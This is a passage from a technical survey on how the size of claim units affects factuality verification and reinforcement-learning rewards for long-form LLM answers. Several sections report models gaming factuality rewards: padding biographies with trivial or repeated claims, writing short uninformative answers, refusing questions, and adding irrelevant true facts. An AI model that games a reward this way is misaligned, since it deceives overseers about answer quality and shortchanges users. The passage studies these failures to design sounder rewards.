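- **False units are more common among snippets.** About 13.6% of snippets are false, compared with 6.5% of the atomic facts in consumer answers and 10.0% in vignette answers. F1 for a rare class rises when that class becomes more common. A verifier that catches half of all false units and wrongly rejects a tenth of true ones would score 0.38 if 8% of units were false and 0.47 if 13.6% were. That is most of GPT-5.4's gain, if the atomic facts were scored against their own labels, as the published counts suggest.
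- **The annotators knew which facts were false.** They saw doctors' verdicts while grouping the facts, and their guidelines told them to keep a false fact separate from true ones around it. An automatic splitter has no such information.

Two other datasets avoid both problems because their labels apply to the whole input. On HealthFC, which has very short claims, grouping the facts left GPT-5.4's score unchanged at 0.672. On MedHallu, whose answers are somewhat longer, the score rose from 0.694 to 0.720. These texts also have fewer facts to group, so Iqbal and colleagues would expect smaller gains.

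Much of the benefit of snippets comes from context. In another test, the verifier also received the question and the full answer, and was told to use them only to interpret the unit. The table gives F1 for the 180 answers in the largest part of the dataset.

| Verifier | Atomic facts alone | Snippets alone | Atomic facts with context | Snippets with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.302 | 0.433 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
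| GPT-4o | 0.328 | 0.416 | 0.338 | 0.301 |

With context, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on atomic facts and snippets, and more accurate on either than on snippets without context. GPT-4o was more accurate on atomic facts than on snippets when both came with context. A snippet therefore serves partly to give the verifier information that it could get from the full answer.

Iqbal and colleagues also rewrote the atomic facts to stand alone, without grouping them. This produced 94% of the gain for snippets that contain one fact, but 26% for snippets that combine several. They attribute the other 74% for combined snippets to grouping. But combining facts also changes how many units are false, so grouping may contribute less than that.

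### Do stronger verifiers need less splitting?

The best unit size may depend on the verifier's strength, but the evidence is mixed, and no study has varied the two cleanly. Hu, Long and Wang found that weaker verifiers gain more from splitting. Presumably a strong verifier can check several linked facts at once, while a weak one may miss a single error in a longer unit. On the long medical answers, however, only the strongest verifier, GPT-5.4, gained significantly from automatic snippets, and with full context it did equally well with either size. On MedHallu's shorter answers, other verifiers also gained significantly from automatic snippets, and the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, gained the most.

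However, model size alone is a poor guide to which unit size works best. In Dey and Collomosse's tests, the largest of the three models gained 1.6 points on average from atomic facts, while the smallest lost about one point. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the newer Llama model also worked best with smaller units than the older one did. All of these models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

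Even a verifier that handles whole sentences perfectly would not make splitting pointless, since locating errors and giving partial credit both depend on it.

### The cost of checking smaller units

Each unit usually needs its own search and its own call to the verifier, so the number of units largely determines the cost. *Distill and Align* gives these averages for the number of units per text:

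| Text | FActScore's prompt | VeriScore's prompt | DAD | Lu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI biography claim | 10.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| FELM answer | 8.9 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| BingChat answer | 72.6 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 1.7 |

Checking 100 BingChat answers would take about 7,260 verifier calls with FActScore's prompt and 3,070 with DAD. Whole-sentence scoring needs one call per sentence.

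In the medical dataset, human-made snippets reduced the number of calls by 56% and automatic ones by 73%. The cost of verification fell less, by 54% for the automatic snippets, because each one is longer than an atomic fact.

Making larger units by first extracting atomic facts and then grouping them also costs money. With GPT-5.4 doing both steps, the complete process cost 19.1% more than checking atomic facts, but with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, it cost 34.1% less. Answer length matters too. Including the calls for splitting, the two-step method needed 64.7% fewer calls on the long medical answers but 27.1% more on HealthFC's short claims. Writing snippets directly from the sentences avoids the extra step and reduced total calls on all three datasets, by 17.3% to 60.1%.

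## How does unit size change the reward signal for a report writer?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each a numerical reward, and training makes higher-reward answers more likely. A factuality score can serve as the reward if a rule combines the verdicts on a report's claim units into one number. Unit size can affect how reliably that number separates better reports from worse ones.

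Most of the systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ reports with rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_G$. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give the advantage of report $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Every token (a word or part of a word) in a report gets the same advantage. Training makes the whole report more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if negative. If all the reports in a group have the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

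Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. Suppose four reports have $n$ units each and contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 false units. If the verifier makes no errors and the reward is the share of supported units, the reports' advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether $n$ is 12 or 120. Smaller units make each mistake in a report a smaller part of its score, but the normalisation cancels this out. As long as each mistake makes exactly one unit false, unit size affects the advantages only when the verifier makes errors.

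### How many verdicts does a report produce?

Reward density is the number of separately scored units that feed the reward, per report or per 1,000 words. The densities in the table are FActScore's sentence and fact counts divided by the average biography length, which Min and colleagues give as 154.5 words for ChatGPT.

| System | Sentences per 1,000 words | Atomic facts per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
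| InstructGPT | 56 | 238 |
| ChatGPT | 51 | 225 |
| PerplexityAI | 65 | 270 |

For ChatGPT, atomic facts therefore give more than four times as many verdicts as sentences. VeriScore would fall in between, since 51 sentences would give about 106 claims at the 2.08 claims per sentence that Song and colleagues found in GPT-4's biographies. Reports that explain and argue probably contain fewer claims per sentence than biographies, which consist mostly of facts.

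At one verifier call per unit, scoring a group of eight 1,000-word reports takes about 1,800 calls with atomic facts and 410 with sentences. The extra calls don't necessarily give training more information, because a program that averages 225 verdicts on a report still outputs one number.

Some researchers use "dense reward" to mean a graded score rather than a pass or fail, while others use it to mean a reward that gives different parts of an answer different credit. Both meanings differ from reward density.

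### Rewarding the share of supported units

The simplest reward is factual precision. Suppose the verifier gives the wrong verdict on each unit with probability $e$, independently of the others. Making one true unit false then lowers the expected score by $(1-2e)/n$, slightly less than $1/n$ because the verifier sometimes gets that unit wrong too. Its random errors give the score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$. The ratio of the two is

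$$\frac{1-2e}{\sqrt{n\,e(1-e)}}.$$

The effect of one false unit shrinks as $1/n$, while the noise shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a single mistake becomes harder to detect as the number of units grows. With $e = 0.02$:

| Units in the report | Drop from one false unit | Standard deviation from verifier errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.0 points | 4.0 points | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.4 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 |
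| 120 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.6 |

If the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, the ratios fall to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Comparing two reports is harder still, because both scores contain random errors. GRPO also normalises scores by dividing by their standard deviation within the group. If eight reports are equally accurate, their scores differ only because of verifier errors, but the resulting advantages are as large as they would be if the reports really differed in accuracy.

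These figures assume that $e$ is the same for every unit size. If smaller units are easier to judge, using them may do no harm. But to keep the ratio at 1.1 when the number of units triples from 40 to 120, the error rate would have to fall to about a third, from 2% to about 0.7%. The tests of verifier accuracy give no reason to expect such a large improvement in general.

The result also reverses if a mistake makes the same share of the units false however many there are. Suppose the second half of an answer about the cellist Harry Marsh describes a different Harry Marsh. About half of the units are false whatever their size, so using more units reduces the noise without changing the drop in score, which makes the problem easier to detect. FActScore's overlapping units have a milder version of this effect, since one wrong detail can make several of them false.

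Verifier errors may not be independent. If a missing document makes the verifier reject a dozen related facts together, splitting those facts further won't average the error out. The noise then shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a single false unit is even harder to detect. But GRPO compares only reports on the same prompt, so if the missing document lowers all of their scores equally, subtracting the mean removes the effect.

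Large units can fail to reward partial corrections, a disadvantage that the ratio does not reflect. Under strict sentence-level scoring, a writer that corrects one of two mistakes in a sentence gains nothing, whereas with atomic facts it gains $1/n$. This could matter a good deal early in training, when a sentence often contains more than one mistake.

### How Thomson scores research reports

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent reward of this kind. Thomson Reuters built the Thomson family of models from open models, for use in legal, tax and journalistic work. Part of the training covers deep research, in which the model searches for documents and writes a report with citations.

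A language model extracts claims from whole paragraphs, with neighbouring sentences added to short ones for context. In a single call, it finds the passages that contain claims, rewrites them to stand alone and splits them into atomic claims. Extraction takes a lot of compute, so the program does it once per report and uses the same list for every claim-based reward, including factuality and relevance to the question. Changing the size of the claims would therefore affect several rewards at once.

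For factuality, a judge compares each claim with the documents cited in its paragraph. The reward is the average of these values:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Entailed by the cited evidence | 1.0 |
| Partially entailed | 0.5 |
| Uncited | 0.1 |
| Cited evidence is irrelevant | 0.05 |
| Contradicted | 0 |

Giving partial support its own value makes the score less sensitive to unit size. If only the year is wrong in the earlier example, "Harry was born in London in 1980", and the judge labels the whole claim partially entailed, it scores 0.5. Splitting it gives one entailed claim and one contradicted claim, which also average 0.5. The scores can still differ, because the judge might label the whole claim contradicted and give it 0. A claim with three facts and one mistake would score 0.67 if split, but 0.5 if left whole and labeled partially entailed.

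A further step gives full credit to an uncited or irrelevant claim if it follows from claims the judge has already verified. This avoids penalizing a writer for not citing an obvious consequence. An overlapping unit such as "Harry was born" can therefore also score 1.0 without evidence of its own.

During the first stage of reinforcement learning for the smaller Thomson model, the share of entailed claims rose from about 47% to 65%. Uncited claims fell from 13% to 1%, and irrelevant ones from 19% to 14%, but the share of contradicted claims fell by only 0.2 points. The model mainly learned to cite evidence for more of its claims and to choose more relevant evidence, rather than to make fewer claims that its sources contradict. Only the smaller model trained on the factuality reward, and in that stage it trained only on report-writing tasks.

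Unit size can also affect which training pairs pass a fixed threshold. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on pairs of better and worse texts. For summaries of retrieved documents and for final reports, they paired the texts with the highest and lowest factuality scores. They discarded the pair if the scores differed by less than 0.10, because the judge's variability might explain so small a gap. If two texts of $n$ claims each differ by one contradicted claim, their scores differ by $1/n$, so the pair is kept only if $n$ is at most ten. Splitting the texts into smaller claims would therefore remove more of these pairs unless the threshold were lowered too.

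Chen, Parker and colleagues also have a way to measure the problem in the earlier calculation. They score several answers to each prompt, repeat each score with the same judge, and estimate

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}.$$

The ratio divides the variance between answers to the same prompt by the variance between repeated scores for the same answer. When it is near 1, signal and noise are about equal. They found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training, and they used it to reject unreliable judge setups. However, the denominator measures only inconsistency, so a judge that wrongly rejects the same claim every time adds nothing to it.

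They used this check to compare judge models, prompts, reasoning effort and the number of criteria per call. They list careful calibration of granularity among their main design choices but report no comparison of different levels.

### Rewarding only reports without errors

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every unit passes and 0 otherwise. A split is lossless if the report is true exactly when all of its units are true. With a perfect verifier, every lossless split of a report gives the same reward, regardless of unit size.

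False alarms, in which the verifier rejects a true unit, change this. If they are independent and occur at a rate of $f$ per unit, a completely correct report with $n$ units passes with probability $(1-f)^n$, by the same multiplication as in the earlier calculation for split claims. The table uses a false-alarm rate of 2%. The last column also assumes that each of the eight reports in a group has a 50% chance of being completely correct and that the verifier catches every incorrect one.

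| Units in the report | Correct reports that pass | Groups that give no update |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 2% |
| 40 | 45% | 13% |
| 120 | 9% | 70% |

If a correct 1,000-word report had as many sentences and atomic facts per word as ChatGPT's writing, it would pass 36% of the time with sentences as units and 1% of the time with atomic facts. As with the share reward, the false-alarm rate per unit would have to fall roughly in proportion to the increase in units to cancel this difference.

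If a report is rewarded only when every unit passes, dividing it into more units makes passes rarer but no less reliable. Suppose the verifier accepts 2% of false units and rejects 2% of true ones. A report with one false unit then passes 1.6% of the time with 12 units and 0.2% with 120. In both cases, a correct report is 49 times as likely to pass. With 120 units, however, most correct reports get zero reward, just as incorrect ones do.

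The last column follows from a formula in Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. If each answer passes with probability $p$, all $G$ answers get the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

Bansal and colleagues trained a model to rewrite search queries in groups of eight. With a pass-or-fail reward, rewards varied within only 6.5% of the groups. A graded reward raised this to 44% and improved search results by up to about 6%. This supports the general concern about all-or-nothing rewards, although query rewriting is a very different task from report writing. Every query failed in 18.3% of groups. If that figure comes from the same run as the 6.5%, every query succeeded in about three-quarters of groups, so uniform success was a more common reason for identical rewards than uniform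 failure.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing factual reward for long answers. A language model extracts the claims from an answer and checks them against reference documents. The factual reward is 1 only if the documents support every claim. Formatting errors and giving too little information can each reduce the total reward by up to 0.2.

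They also use dynamic sampling, which replaces groups in which every answer gets the same reward. This keeps training from stalling, but generating the discarded answers still takes computing time. In the 120-unit example, the model would have to write about 3.3 groups for each usable one, compared with 1.02 at 12 units.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before and after training.

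| Test | Answers with no unsupported claim | Supported claims | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 5.0% → 44.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 |
| FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 |

The first column overstates the improvement on FActScore, because an answer with no claims counts as correct and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of those questions. The number of claims also fell on every test. An all-or-nothing reward encourages this, since each extra claim is another chance to fail. But on FActScore the average number of supported claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, so the model did more than shorten its answers. Wang and colleagues did not also train a model on the share of supported claims, so the results don't show which reward works better.

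The same results suggest that assuming independent false alarms makes the calculation too pessimistic. Before training, LongFact answers had 22.6 claims on average, of which 89.9% were supported. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, about 9% of answers would have none, but 38% had none. Some of the gap comes from variation in answer length, and the rest presumably comes from errors clustering in some answers. If a verifier's false alarms cluster in the same way, more correct reports will pass than the table predicts.

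### Checking the whole answer at once

Chen, Asai and colleagues propose Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which doesn't split the answer into claims. A search program picks up to eight passages from documents collected for the prompt. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside these passages and looks for contradictions between them. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 otherwise.

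The rule treats the whole answer as a single unit, so false alarms don't multiply with the number of claims. A long answer still gives the verifier more to misread, and the verifier has to find every error in one call. The rule is also more lenient than requiring support for every claim, because it doesn't penalize statements that the passages don't mention.

Avoiding claim extraction made the reward two to four times as fast to compute as one based on VeriScore. Training also reduced the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, although the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model learned to get the reward by writing short, uninformative answers.

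### Giving credit to the sentence that contains the claim

All of these rewards give the whole report a single score. If a report has one false sentence and a below-average score, training makes its accurate sentences less likely too. Splitting the report into smaller units doesn't help, because the program still combines the verdicts into one number.

A third design gives each part of the report its own credit. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, write the credit for token $h$ of answer $g$ as

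$$c_{g,h} = A_g + w_{g,h}.$$

Ordinary GRPO uses only $A_g$, which is the same for every token in an answer. The extra term $w_{g,h}$ can vary by token, so in a factuality reward it could be negative for the words that make a false claim and zero elsewhere.

Smaller units make the reward signal more useful because they help locate errors. ChatGPT's biographies have about 20 words per sentence and 4.5 per atomic fact. If the facts didn't overlap, the reward would penalize a few words for a wrong year instead of a whole sentence.

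The penalty also doesn't shrink as $1/n$, because the program never averages it with the other verdicts. Finer units produce more false alarms, but each one affects less text. With a 2% false-alarm rate, a correct 1,000-word report would get about one wrong penalty if the units are 20-word sentences, or about 4.5 if they are facts of about 4.5 words. Either way, the wrong penalties cover about 20 words.

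Atomic facts often share words, so they don't divide a text this neatly. If a report gives the wrong year for the founding of Marsh's quartet, the penalty could also fall on the correct statement that he founded it. A unit that a model has rewritten to stand alone may contain words from elsewhere in the report. Some errors also have no single location. If two sentences are true but the report puts the events they describe in the wrong order, it's unclear which sentence should lose credit. A program can always find a whole sentence in the text, although a sentence is a larger unit than necessary.

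None of the systems described above assigns credit this way. Thomson comes closest, with a reward based on whether each sentence is material to the report's advice, but it averages the sentence labels into one number and gives every token the same advantage.

### Is detailed credit worth the cost?

Singh and colleagues tested detailed credit on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They did not study factual claims or reports. Their main method works as follows:

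1. The program cuts a solution into six segments.
2. At each of the five cuts, the model writes four new continuations from that point.
3. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates how promising the solution is so far.
4. Each segment receives credit for the change in this estimate from its start to its end.

The continuations accounted for 91% of all the text generated during training. With the same number of generated tokens, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates, compared with 50 for the detailed reward. The result therefore depended on what the researchers held equal. These are the differences in accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model:

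| Held equal | Detailed reward compared with ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

With one continuation per cut instead of four, the reward still trailed by 2.2 points at equal training time. Two versions of a learned predictor, which needs no continuations, finished 0.4 points behind and 0.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO at equal tokens. At equal training time, they trailed it by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

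These results are good evidence that a reward can look useful per update and still be a poor use of computing power, but they are weak evidence against assigning credit to individual sentences in reports. A factuality reward based on split claims already has a verdict for each unit, so assigning those verdicts to the right sentences would require no extra continuations. Most of the work is in extraction, search and verification, and it increases with the number of units. Verdicts on claims also differ from estimates of whether a partial solution will succeed, because a weak step in a mathematical solution may still lead to the right answer, whereas a false date stays false whatever text follows it.

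### Has anyone changed only the unit size?

None of these training runs changes only the unit size, so the calculations about signal and noise remain untested in training. The closest comparison comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues, who trained the same two models with Binary RAR and with a reward equal to the share of claims that VeriScore's method finds supported. In the table, the figures for unsupported claims are averages over two sets of long answers, and AlpacaEval tests general answer quality.

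| Model | Reward | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 66.2% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriScore | 46.9% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Binary RAR | 37.7% | 43.0 |

Binary RAR did better on both measures, but the two rewards differ in more than unit size. Binary RAR checks the whole answer for contradictions and gives a pass or fail, while the other reward checks separate claims for support and gives a graded score. They also retrieve different amounts of evidence.

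The researchers tried three variants to separate some of these differences. One passed an answer if at least half of its claims had support, another scored it by the share of its claims without a contradiction, and the third rated the whole answer's factuality from 0 to 10. They report that all three were open to exploitation or sensitive to style. The result for the third variant suggests that checking the whole answer isn't enough to prevent these problems. None of the variants required every separate claim to be free of contradictions, which would come closest to isolating the effect of splitting.

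The advantage of Binary RAR also depends on how researchers measure it. *Only Say What You Know* compares the same two types of reward on four models, using an F1 score that combines the share and number of supported claims.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
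| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards are less than a point apart on every model, and neither is consistently ahead. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the F1 score can penalise a model for making fewer supported claims. The F1 score is also a version of VeriScore, so it may favour the model trained on VeriScore's verdicts.

Wang and colleagues also changed the number of units, by adding claims from the model's reasoning to those from its final answer. This improved results when the model had a reference text but made them worse on LongFact. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evaluator treated tentative steps in the reasoning as final claims. The experiment changed which text was scored, so it provides little evidence about how finely to split a report.

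A direct test would change only the splitter, keep the prompts, verifier, evidence and reward rule the same, and compare models trained with the same amount of compute. It would also need to score the final reports at more than one unit size, since a model trained on atomic facts might do best on a test that counts atomic facts. A simpler first step, which requires no training, would be to split one set of reports in several ways and compare the signal-to-noise ratios, as Thomson's developers did for their judges.

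## Can a writer gain by producing more units?

If a score uses precision alone, a writer can gain by producing fewer units. Suppose an answer has $k$ supported units out of $n$. Adding a claim raises the answer's expected precision only if the claim's probability of being supported is higher than $k/n$. A writer maximizing precision should therefore drop every claim that is less likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. Dropping those claims raises the average, so more claims fall below it, until only the safest ones are left. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by refusing often or by stating fewer facts.

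Longer answers tend to be less precise. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies, varying only the length requested in the prompt. Precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, about 89.5% of the extra facts were correct. A reader who wants to know more about the person would probably welcome the extra facts, but they lower precision.

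The main cause seems to be that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Min and colleagues suggested that early mistakes also lead to later ones, but Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this. When they put an error in the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue, the precision of the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the error.

A writer can also raise precision by adding claims that are certain to be true, such as "Harry was born". Most attempts to stop writers from leaving out facts count the supported units, which can increase the reward for such padding.

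### Setting a target number of units

FActScore's program penalizes answers with fewer than 10 units, although the published formula has no such penalty. Whether an answer reaches 10 depends on the splitter. A three-sentence biography would have about 13 units at the rate of FActScore's splitter and about eight at the rate of WiCE's, so it would lose points only with WiCE's.

SAFE introduced a more ambitious target called F1@K, which VeriScore also uses. If an answer has $N$ units, of which $S$ are supported, Song and colleagues define precision and recall as

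$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of supported units needed for perfect recall. The score combines the two:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

An answer with no supported units scores 0.

Suppose 20 of an answer's 25 units are supported and $K$ is 40. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1@K is 0.62. If another splitter produces twice as many units from the same text, 40 of 50 are supported. Precision is still 0.8, but recall is now 1 and F1@K is 0.89. Doubling is realistic because, in biographies, FActScore's splitter produces about twice as many units per sentence as VeriScore's.

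As long as $S$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{N+K}.$$

Multiplying $S$ and $N$ by the same factor raises this score, because $K$ stays fixed. The gain stops once $S$ reaches $K$.

Song and colleagues reduce the problem by setting $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in each domain. Their values of $K$ range from 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers. If a new splitter doubles every count, $K$ doubles too and the scores stay the same. This works only if the evaluator recalculates $K$ for each splitter. The median also depends on which models are included, since adding several models that give long answers would raise it.

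Other evaluators fix $K$ in advance. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a $K$ of 100 for LongFact prompts and, like SAFE, adds an instruction to give as many details and examples as possible. An answer with 30 supported units out of 40 scores 0.83 with a $K$ of 32 and 0.43 with a $K$ of 100.

F1@K discourages refusals. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Qwen3-8B to abstain when uncertain lowered its average F1@K from 65.6 to 30.2. But Song and colleagues point out that the score can also penalise a short answer that is all the user needs. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per answer and averaged 43.5, while another wrote about 16 and averaged 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter answers.

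Liu and colleagues consider the choice of $K$ subjective and report only precision for TriQua. They also mention VeriFact, which estimates recall by comparing an answer with a list of reference facts. Splitting the answer more finely shouldn't raise this recall if the evaluator checks whether the answer as a whole covers each reference fact. But someone still has to write the list and decide how finely to divide it.

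### Trivial and repeated claims

Precision and F1@K both give credit for a supported unit even if it tells the reader nothing new. Jiang and colleagues point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To prevent this, their program, Core, selects a subset of the units before the verifier checks them.

Core first gives each unit a weight $w_i$. It then sets $x_i$ to 1 for the units it keeps and 0 for the others, choosing the values that

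$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i+x_j\le 1 \text{ if either unit entails the other.}$$

The constraint removes paraphrases and overlapping statements. For example, Core can't keep both "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot". A second constraint requires a minimum share of the selected units to follow from the text they came from.

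The weights measure how informative each unit is. Jiang and colleagues start with a list $H$ of statements that would be true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". The weight of a claim $c$ is

$$w(c) = -\log P(c\mid H),$$

so a claim that is very likely given the list has a weight close to zero. A trained model estimates the probabilities, and a small deduction makes the weights of the most obvious claims negative, which excludes them.

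In the example of Harry's birth, where only the year is wrong, Core should remove "Harry was born" and reduce the score from 2/3 to 1/2. But it doesn't determine whether the place and year belong in one unit. If 2% of people with biographies were born in London, 1% were born in 1980, and the two are independent, the separate claims have weights of 3.9 and 4.6, using natural logarithms. The combined claim has a probability of 0.02%, so its weight is 8.5, the sum of the other two. Core therefore ranks the two splits equally, and a tiny error in the estimated probabilities could determine whether the sentence scores 0 or 1/2.

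To test whether models could exploit precision scores, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims. They scored these biographies for 112 people, along with ordinary ones by Mistral. The table gives factual precision in percent.

| Scoring method | Core used? | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial |
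|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | No | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| FActScore | Yes | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 0.7 |
| FActScore with Russellian splitter | No | 53.9 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| FActScore with Russellian splitter | Yes | 48.3 | 43.6 | 26.0 | 2.2 |
| SAFE | No | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| SAFE | Yes | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 |

Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies scored higher than Mistral's ordinary ones under all three methods. Repetition helped GPT-2 much less, giving it a score of 35.4% under FActScore, probably because a model has to produce a true claim before it can repeat one.

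With Core, the ordinary biographies always score highest. However, the adjusted score is no longer simply the share of statements that are true. GPT-2's trivial biographies fall from 82.2% to 0.7% because Core removes most of their true statements. Core can also lower the scores of ordinary answers, such as Mistral's answers to medical questions, which fell from 83.4% to 71.3% with SAFE.

Core doesn't make the score independent of the splitter either. The FActScore and Russellian rows use the same verifier and evidence, so they can be compared directly. For trivial biographies, their scores differ by 7.1 points without Core and by 7.4 points in the opposite direction with Core.

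In another test, the researchers made about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies false and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but not on the Core-adjusted version. The tests had no human labels of the correct scores, so they show that Core resists these two tricks, but not that its scores are accurate in general.

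### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent similar problems during reinforcement learning. They worried that a model rewarded for precision would write shorter answers, and that a model also rewarded for detail would add correct facts that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

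Their reward has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the judge prefers the answer}].$$

$T$ is the number of claims that VeriScore's method extracts, and $F$ is the number it finds supported. The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second part rewards detail. For the third part, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model, and the bracket equals 1 if it picks the new answer and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the weights on detail and relevance. A badly formatted answer gets −1 in total.

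The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
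| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0 and cut the number of unsupported claims by more than half. Fine-tuning on the most precise of several sampled answers, without reinforcement learning, reduced the number of supported claims to 17.5.

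The third row is better evidence that counting claims can mislead, because its model has the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read the model's answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

Their main model uses precision and relevance with no reward for detail, and its supported claims still increased by 23%. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 produced 88% more supported claims than before training, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

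The detail term is less sensitive to the splitter than a fixed $K$ is. If the splitter doubles every count, $\log(1+F)$ rises by almost the same amount for every answer, about 0.69 before weighting. The version of GRPO used here subtracts the group's average reward, which almost cancels the increase. An answer still gains if its wording makes it split into more supported claims than the others.

### When is an uncertain claim worth adding?

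The scores also differ in how much they encourage guessing. Suppose an answer has 40 units, 30 of them supported, and the writer is considering one more claim. The table, calculated from the formulas above, gives the probability of support above which adding the claim raises the expected score. The value for the training reward assumes that the judge's preference stays the same.

| Score or reward | Add the claim if its chance of support is above |
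|---|---|
| Precision | 75% |
| F1@K, $K=26$ | 75% |
| F1@K, $K=32$ | 42% |
| F1@K, $K=100$ | 21% |
| Training reward, $\lambda=0$ | 73% |
| Training reward, $\lambda=0.01$ | 72% |
| Training reward, $\lambda=0.1$ | 65% |

Under F1@K, while an answer has fewer than $K$ supported units, adding a claim raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is above $S/(N+K)$. With a $K$ of 100, even claims that are wrong almost four times in five raise the score on average. Once the answer has $K$ supported units, as it does with VeriScore's $K$ of 26 for biographies, a guess raises the expected score only if it is about as likely to be supported as the rest of the answer.

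A finer split therefore changes both the score and what the writer should do. If splitting turns the 30 supported units into 60 out of 80, the supported count exceeds a $K$ of 32, and the threshold rises from 42% to about 75%.

### What have models learned in training?

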